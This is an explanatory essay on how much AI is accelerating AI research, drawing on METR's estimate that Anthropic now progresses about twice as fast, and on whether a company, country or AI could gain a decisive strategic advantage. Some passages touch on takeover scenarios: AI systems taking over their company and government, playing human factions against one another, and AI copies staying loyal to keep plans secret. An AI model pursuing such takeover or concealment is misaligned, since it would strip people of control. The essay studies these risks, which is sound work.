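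METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.75 that Redwood Research's post gives for a true fourfold gain. So either AI had by October reached roughly a level of usefulness that Redwood Research had considered very unlikely, or METR's estimate is too high. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR's staff that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR saw some signs that AI's independent work would soon matter more.

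Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

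### How far to trust the doubling

METR acknowledges that AECI, which consists of tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different analyses of the same data put the speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the case for a doubling would be weaker, because some of the measured acceleration would come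 from that error rather than from faster research.

Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower than METR's estimate but had been moving towards it. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and it later gave a figure of about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

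METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released, so that sequence doesn't show that the pace rose from month to month. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi points out that one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that harder to argue in Anthropic's case, but few outsiders can examine them.

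Despite these doubts, METR's findings are stronger evidence than another staff survey would be. Its researchers could compare several kinds of internal data and had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

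METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Anthropic redacted much of that analysis, so outside readers can't compare it with the arguments about experiments and retraining in the previous section.

### Whether AI research can be checked like mathematics

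The loop could strengthen quickly if AI research is the kind of work that AI learns fastest, and Dwarkesh Patel argues that it is. In competitive programming and well-defined mathematics problems, a program can check the answers, so developers can give AI thousands of rounds of practice. In such fields, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel says a program can check AI research too.

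He expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. Today's systems work at about ten times human speed and don't need nights or weekends off, so he estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person. (Working 168 hours a week instead of 40, at ten times the speed, comes to 42 times as much.) He also expects AI engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many simulated tasks for AI systems to practise on.

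Naam partly agrees. He expects AI to become superhuman at work that software can check completely, such as games, formal mathematics and some programming. He and Patel disagree about how much of AI research is work of this kind.

Some AI research can be checked quickly. If an AI rewrites code to make a model run faster, a test can show within minutes whether the new code is faster and gives the same output. A new model design, however, may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research that takes little time and computing power to check.

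They show how this could produce a burst of progress that then fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process infinitely efficient, training would still need half as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

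AI could also improve rapidly at checkable work and much more slowly at everything else. Benchmarks of checkable tasks, such as those in AECI, would then show an acceleration that barely affected most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. They acknowledge that the acceleration might not stay limited to checkable work, because a system built to optimise benchmarks might discover, for example, a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

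Patel's argument gives a good reason to expect the link from AI capability to research effort to keep strengthening. But it doesn't show that this will happen in every part of the research, and the parts where it doesn't would eventually determine how fast the research as a whole advances.

### What the measurements rule out

Public ECI scores still follow a nearly straight line over time. People who expect rising difficulty to outweigh AI's help can cite this as a sign that the help has so far changed little.

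But a straight line on this index means that algorithms are improving exponentially, because each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points. Nor is a straight line evidence of weak returns, since a loop of steady strength would also produce one. If s had been 0.4 throughout, progress would have been 1.7 times as fast as without AI's help, and the line would still be straight.

An upward bend also does not prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method of this kind can speed up progress whether people or AI systems came up with it. For this reason, METR's attempt to separate AI's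 contribution from other causes matters more than the 1.9 figure, and the redaction of so much of that evidence is a loss.

If AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the loop's strength is about 0.4. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, the strength is about 0.2, which is the top of Naam's range. These figures assume that the pace has already settled. Because it settles gradually, a speed-up that took about a year could come from a somewhat stronger loop.

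It has therefore become hard to argue that AI adds almost nothing to its own development, at least at Anthropic. It is also hard to argue that an explosion is already well under way, because the pace has roughly doubled in a year and people still direct the work. The data fit both a feedback loop that stays at half the strength needed to sustain itself and one that is about to pass that threshold. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would keep progress at about twice its old pace for as long as outside inputs kept growing. If the loop were self-sustaining, the pace would triple and then quadruple even if the company's staff and computing stopped growing.

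## What the growth rate implies for a single dominant AI

The last of the four claims against a runaway AI is that no singleton (a single highest decision-maker for the whole world) would form. If every advance takes more work than the one before, a leading company has to spend more and more on each step, while its rivals copy the finished work for less. Its lead then stays too small to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for world domination. This argument is strong if progress is linear but much weaker otherwise.

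### A rival four months behind

Suppose two companies follow the same growth path, with one four months behind. The leader is always four months ahead, but how much more it can do than its rival depends on the path.

In the table, A is the number of AI workers a company can run. This number has a true zero, so ratios make sense. Under linear growth, the leader starts with 16 units and the rival with 12, and each adds one unit a month. Under exponential growth, both double every four months. Under hyperbolic growth, A = 1/(t* − t), with the asymptote t* at month 12.

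| Month | Leader's A divided by rival's: linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 1.17 | 2 | 5 |

Under linear growth, the leader is always four units ahead, so its relative advantage shrinks. By month 100 it has only 4% more than its rival. Under exponential growth, the gap in units doubles every four months but the ratio stays at 2. On the hyperbolic path both the gap and the ratio grow, and a week before the asymptote the leader has 18 times as many AI workers as its rival. (Real growth would probably slow down before then, because the rounds of self-improvement can't keep getting shorter.)

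The ratio is usually a better guide to power than the absolute difference. Four thousand extra AI workers are a huge advantage over a rival with one thousand, but hardly any over a rival with a million.

The lead in time also matters because it limits how long others have to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a scenario in which the last century's progress is squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would then take three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People and institutions wouldn't speed up to match. At that pace, a company four months ahead would have a technological lead of more than three years by today's standards, but governments would still have only four months to decide how to respond.

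Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This could happen without a singularity. If AI ability doubles every year, a system with a four-month lead is 26% more capable than its rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 170,000 times. All three paths are exponential, so a forecast of "only exponential" growth does little to rule out a dominant AI.

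It is much harder to say how large a ratio would be enough. In the discussion under Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

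If productivity doubles every four months and everyone else gets the same technology later, the team would need a 53-month lead to be 10,000 times as productive as the rest of the world. A company that starts with $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold advantage, but that still takes a 27-month lead.

Another participant thought this set the bar too high, because a project could concentrate on overpowering armies or stealing what others produce. But to Christiano, AI seemed better suited to production than to war, so he expected governments to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets before the firm could start taking everyone else's.

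### Whether harder steps keep leads small

If, as Chollet assumes, each equal step takes a fixed multiple of the research needed for the one before, rising difficulty keeps leads small. For example, if each step takes twice as much research as the last, a project that has done eight times as much research as its rival is only three steps ahead, whether the two have taken about five steps or about fifty.

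If difficulty rises as a power law instead, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the technology r times, where r is the returns ratio. A leader with eight times its rival's cumulative research has done three more doublings of research, so its technology is 2^(3r) times as advanced. This is 2.8 times if r is 0.5, 8 times if r is 1, and 18 times if r is 1.4, the central estimate for computer vision. In all these cases, the project with more resources can be far ahead even though each doubling of the technology can take more research than the last.

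Copying reduces these leads. Suppose copying a step takes a rival half the resources the leader needed to discover it. Under Chollet's premise, this shortens the rival's lag by one step, so a rival with an eighth of the leader's resources trails by two steps instead of three, and one with half the leader's resources keeps up. Under the power law with r at 1, the same saving cuts an eightfold lead to a fourfold one.

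AI companies have found it hard to stop others from copying their work. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several mathematics and coding tests. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) says that DeepSeek copied American training techniques and improved on them. It adds that even the announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with the computing spent on each answer, made similar systems much easier to build.

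Bostrom agreed that imitation holds leaders back, and he thought ideas had begun to spread faster over the centuries. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, whereas the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. But he didn't think this effect would always grow as the gap widened. A rival far enough behind may not understand the leader's work well enough to copy it, or may lack the equipment to use it. A leader far enough ahead may also be able to sabotage its rivals or prevent leaks.

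So the second premise is roughly right about AI today, at least for methods that a competent rival can infer from a public product. It may stop being right if the leader no longer needs to release its best systems.

### Bostrom's case for one project and Hanson's for many

Bostrom compared the length of a take-off with the usual gap between competitors. If the leader finishes its take-off before the next project begins its own, it will have no serious rival for a time. He looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century for military or symbolic reasons. The nearest competitor was behind by very roughly 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months.

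The table applies those gaps to take-offs of different lengths.

| Length of take-off | Races in which the leader would have finished before its rival began |
| --- | --- |
| One week | 6 of 6 |
| Six months | 3 of 6 |
| Four years | 2 of 6 |
| Ten years | none |

This is a good argument that speed favours a single leader, but six races between two superpowers are weak evidence about the gap between AI companies. In many of these races, the country that was behind had help from spies and published research. Finishing first also doesn't guarantee domination, as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb showed.

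Bostrom also expected an AI project to suffer less from the problems that slow large organisations. Human employees have their own aims, and some leave for competitors and take secrets with them. An AI system could consist of parts with the same goals, so it could keep its plans secret for longer and grow without becoming harder to manage. This depends on the copies of an AI remaining loyal to one another, which he considered possible but not certain.

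The economist Robin Hanson expected many competing projects. He defended this view in contributions such as "Shared AI Wins" to a long online debate with Yudkowsky, which they later published as a book. He thought AI would improve through many separate advances across the economy, with no single insight that would let one project race ahead. Projects that exchanged their improvements would therefore do better than a project that tried to produce everything itself.

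Suppose ten projects each produce the same number of ideas. If nine of them share their ideas only with each other and the tenth works alone, each of the nine can draw on nine times as many ideas as the tenth. But if the nine publish their work openly, the tenth can read all of it while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it has more ideas to draw on than any other project.

Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on whether a secretive project loses access to what others know. It would lose access if companies traded their improvements under contract, but would mostly keep it if the others published papers and released models that anyone could study. Either way, a secretive project can't sell what it hides, so it has less revenue to spend on chips and staff.

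### How large leads are now

First place in public rankings has passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic several times since 2024, which suggests that their leads last months rather than years. The recent trend on Epoch AI's index (ECI) is 15 points a year, so a one-point lead equals about 24 days and a five-point lead about four months.

Open-weight models, which anyone with enough computers can download and run, are another check on the leaders. R1 was open-weight, so in that case the gap between a new kind of closed model and a comparable open one was also about four months. One case can't establish the typical delay, and it may be longer for advances that depend on very large training runs.

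Public rankings can hide much larger leads because they compare only the models companies have released. If one company releases each model immediately and another holds each one back for six months, the two can appear level when the second is six months ahead. The internal models would also matter most for self-improvement, since a company's researchers can use them before any customer does.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on unreleased models, shows how a lead could grow without the public seeing it. If Anthropic now improves at 1.9 times the old pace of 15 points a year, as METR estimated, and a rival improves at 1.4 times that pace, METR's figure for all developers together, Anthropic would gain 7.5 points a year on the rival, or about four months of the rival's progress.

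This is only an illustration, because the 1.4 includes Anthropic's own models and measurement error may explain part of the difference. Still, Ord warns about this kind of divergence, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

### One dominant power after a slow take-off

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published in January 2021, Kokotajlo restates his withdrawn argument that a slow take-off could let one project dominate, and explains what went wrong. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

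He thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough to dominate. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast during a slow take-off, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so a company that began with one and kept it for a few years might become dominant.

His mistake was to measure the lead by the number of ideas the leader kept secret, and then treat that number as a lead in time. Suppose the world produces 100 relevant ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast, rivals can produce 300 ideas in less than four months. The leader still has all its secret ideas, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

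If Kokotajlo is right that the required lead in time shrinks in proportion to the pace of progress, the required lead in ideas stays the same. With these numbers (which are not his), a 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is a three-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year. A leader with 300 secret ideas has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up, so the speed-up alone doesn't help it. When a commenter suggested measuring the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo agreed that a better model could probably be built that way.

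The outcome therefore depends on how many new discoveries the leader makes and keeps to itself. Kokotajlo thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably have enough. In the example, such a company would have 3,000 new secret ideas by the time the world had produced 10,000, if it kept its 30% share and nobody else rediscovered them. A company with a 10% share would have only 1,000.

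Kokotajlo still expects a decisive strategic advantage to be more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because spying and leaks probably won't speed up as much as AI research. This claim seems plausible, but it is much weaker than his original conclusion. His review even describes a force that automatically works against domination when many groups contribute to progress.

A slow take-off could also produce a dominant power if one project kept growing faster than the others. Under linear growth, its relative lead is limited, because a project that gains twice as much each month as its rival ends up at most about twice as far along. Under exponential growth, the ratio between them can keep growing without limit. If the leader's ability doubles every four months and its rival's every five, the ratio doubles every 20 months and reaches eight times its starting value after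 five years.

Control of computing power could have the same effect even if everyone used the same software. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many copies of the same AI. Forethought suggests that a company with a temporary lead in algorithms could make that lead permanent by buying most of the world's AI chips, since the company would attract more investment and could earn more from each chip. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends preventing such concentration by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

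Companies and governments could also gain power through politics. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano found it plausible for a major country, but not a company, to pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo, however, was imagining a company that takes over the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods rather than war, probably after its own AI systems have taken over the company.

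Readers of Grace's summary disagreed in a similar way about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. One saw it as proof that a few hundred men with better technology could defeat millions. Others pointed out that the Spaniards benefited from disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also use human factions against one another, so needing allies doesn't make conquest impossible. But the outcome then depends on divisions among the defenders as well as the attacker's technology, and a growth curve can't predict those divisions.

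Finally, rival projects could merge, or governments could set up a single authority by treaty. A slow take-off gives them more time to negotiate but may give them less reason to, because nobody expects a competitor to suddenly pull far ahead. In *Superintelligence 28*, another of the reading group's summaries, the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if AI development is long and incremental. This objection doesn't apply to an open project.

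### Several powers after a fast take-off

A fast take-off can still leave several powerful projects if they start close together. On the hyperbolic path from the first table, the leader has twice its rival's ability when the time left before the asymptote equals its lead. If two companies are a week apart, the leader doesn't reach that point until a week before the asymptote. A month before the asymptote, it is only 23% ahead. If growth levels off then, the companies end up with nearly equal ability.

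Theft could close even a large gap. A rival that steals a trained model gets the results of years of research at once, although it still needs computers to run the model and may not know how to improve it. A company can also lose part of its lead by selling access to its AI, because, as Forethought notes, other countries can train their own systems on the AI's output.

A commenter in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a forum discussion of Forethought's essay, argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI takes over the research. The commenter reasons that no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company of AI systems in a data centre. The commenter concludes that even a small country could easily outgrow the rest of the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

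Those two conditions are a lot to assume, because other countries would have a strong reason to attack a small country that was about to dominate the world. The project would also have to survive the earlier period, when people still know its secrets and rivals can steal a model that is almost good enough.

Surprise may therefore matter as much as speed. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in ability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world didn't expect them. For example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if its capacity for AI research suddenly became more valuable than anything else. He thought this unlikely, and less likely the more openly people discussed it. Without such rapid changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Investors and governments have begun to pay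 close attention to AI since he wrote in 2014, so a complete surprise now seems less likely.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's essay explores how the largest economy could come to dominate without a war or a sudden breakthrough. If economic growth keeps accelerating, that economy could grow until every other economy is tiny by comparison. The essay presents this idea as tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

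If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, an economy could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Forethought models this with the hyperbolic equation dY/dt = kY², where Y is a country's output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

The next table applies that equation to two economies that begin with 60% and 40% of world output and have no contact with each other.

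| Growth of the larger economy so far | Growth of the smaller economy so far | Larger economy's share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 60% |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 67% |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98% |

With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the larger economy would keep its 60% share. With a growth exponent of one-half, its share would fall towards 50%. So this route requires faster-than-exponential growth that lasts long enough for economies to grow many times over. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up economic growth significantly.

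The United States has about a quarter of world output, but if the other countries traded with one another, they would count as one economy three times as large, which would outgrow the American one. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

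A leading country would also suffer if it stopped trading, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought thinks the country might accept the loss. If ending trade temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. With output doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

The most serious objection is that followers can copy. After the Second World War, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. Forethought expects a lot of copying after human-level AI too, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI systems would earn the most by, for instance, telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation that they build, would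 then be in Germany.

The American government could forbid such sales, but doing so would make its own companies poorer and shut out friendly democracies. Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort of this kind. It considers an alliance that limits authoritarian countries' access to AI the most likely version, since the United States already restricts exports of AI chips. The alliance's members would have to trust one another, because a majority could later exclude the rest in the same way.

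The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner is much more confident in *The free world must prevail*, an essay from *Situational Awareness*. He expects that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that within a decade at most, the leaders' economies would far surpass those behind. He also expects the leaders' robot factories to produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

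Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on rivals staying behind, but not on growth accelerating. If one country grows by 30% a year for ten years while another grows by 3%, the ratio of their sizes rises about tenfold. But if the second country gets the same technology one year later, its size relative to the first falls by less than a quarter. Aschenbrenner says that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years, which is plausible, but a rival might modernize its military before then.

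An economic lead might also become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Others can catch up once its technology stops improving, but if it has taken 90% of the solar system's energy and materials by then, it can keep its share after everyone has the same technology. To increase its share, it would have to take a larger fraction of those resources than its fraction of world output, and Forethought is unsure whether being first would allow that.

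A single company's main obstacle to dominance is its small share of the world's physical equipment. Forethought imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and machines, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company expects to lose its monopoly in nine months, its equipment would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's in time. Forethought originally thought the company would probably fail, because it expected a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI. At that rate, catching up would take almost nine years. In a later note, Forethought called the scenario more plausible, because the company might start building only after a software intelligence explosion, when far more capable AI could design the machines.
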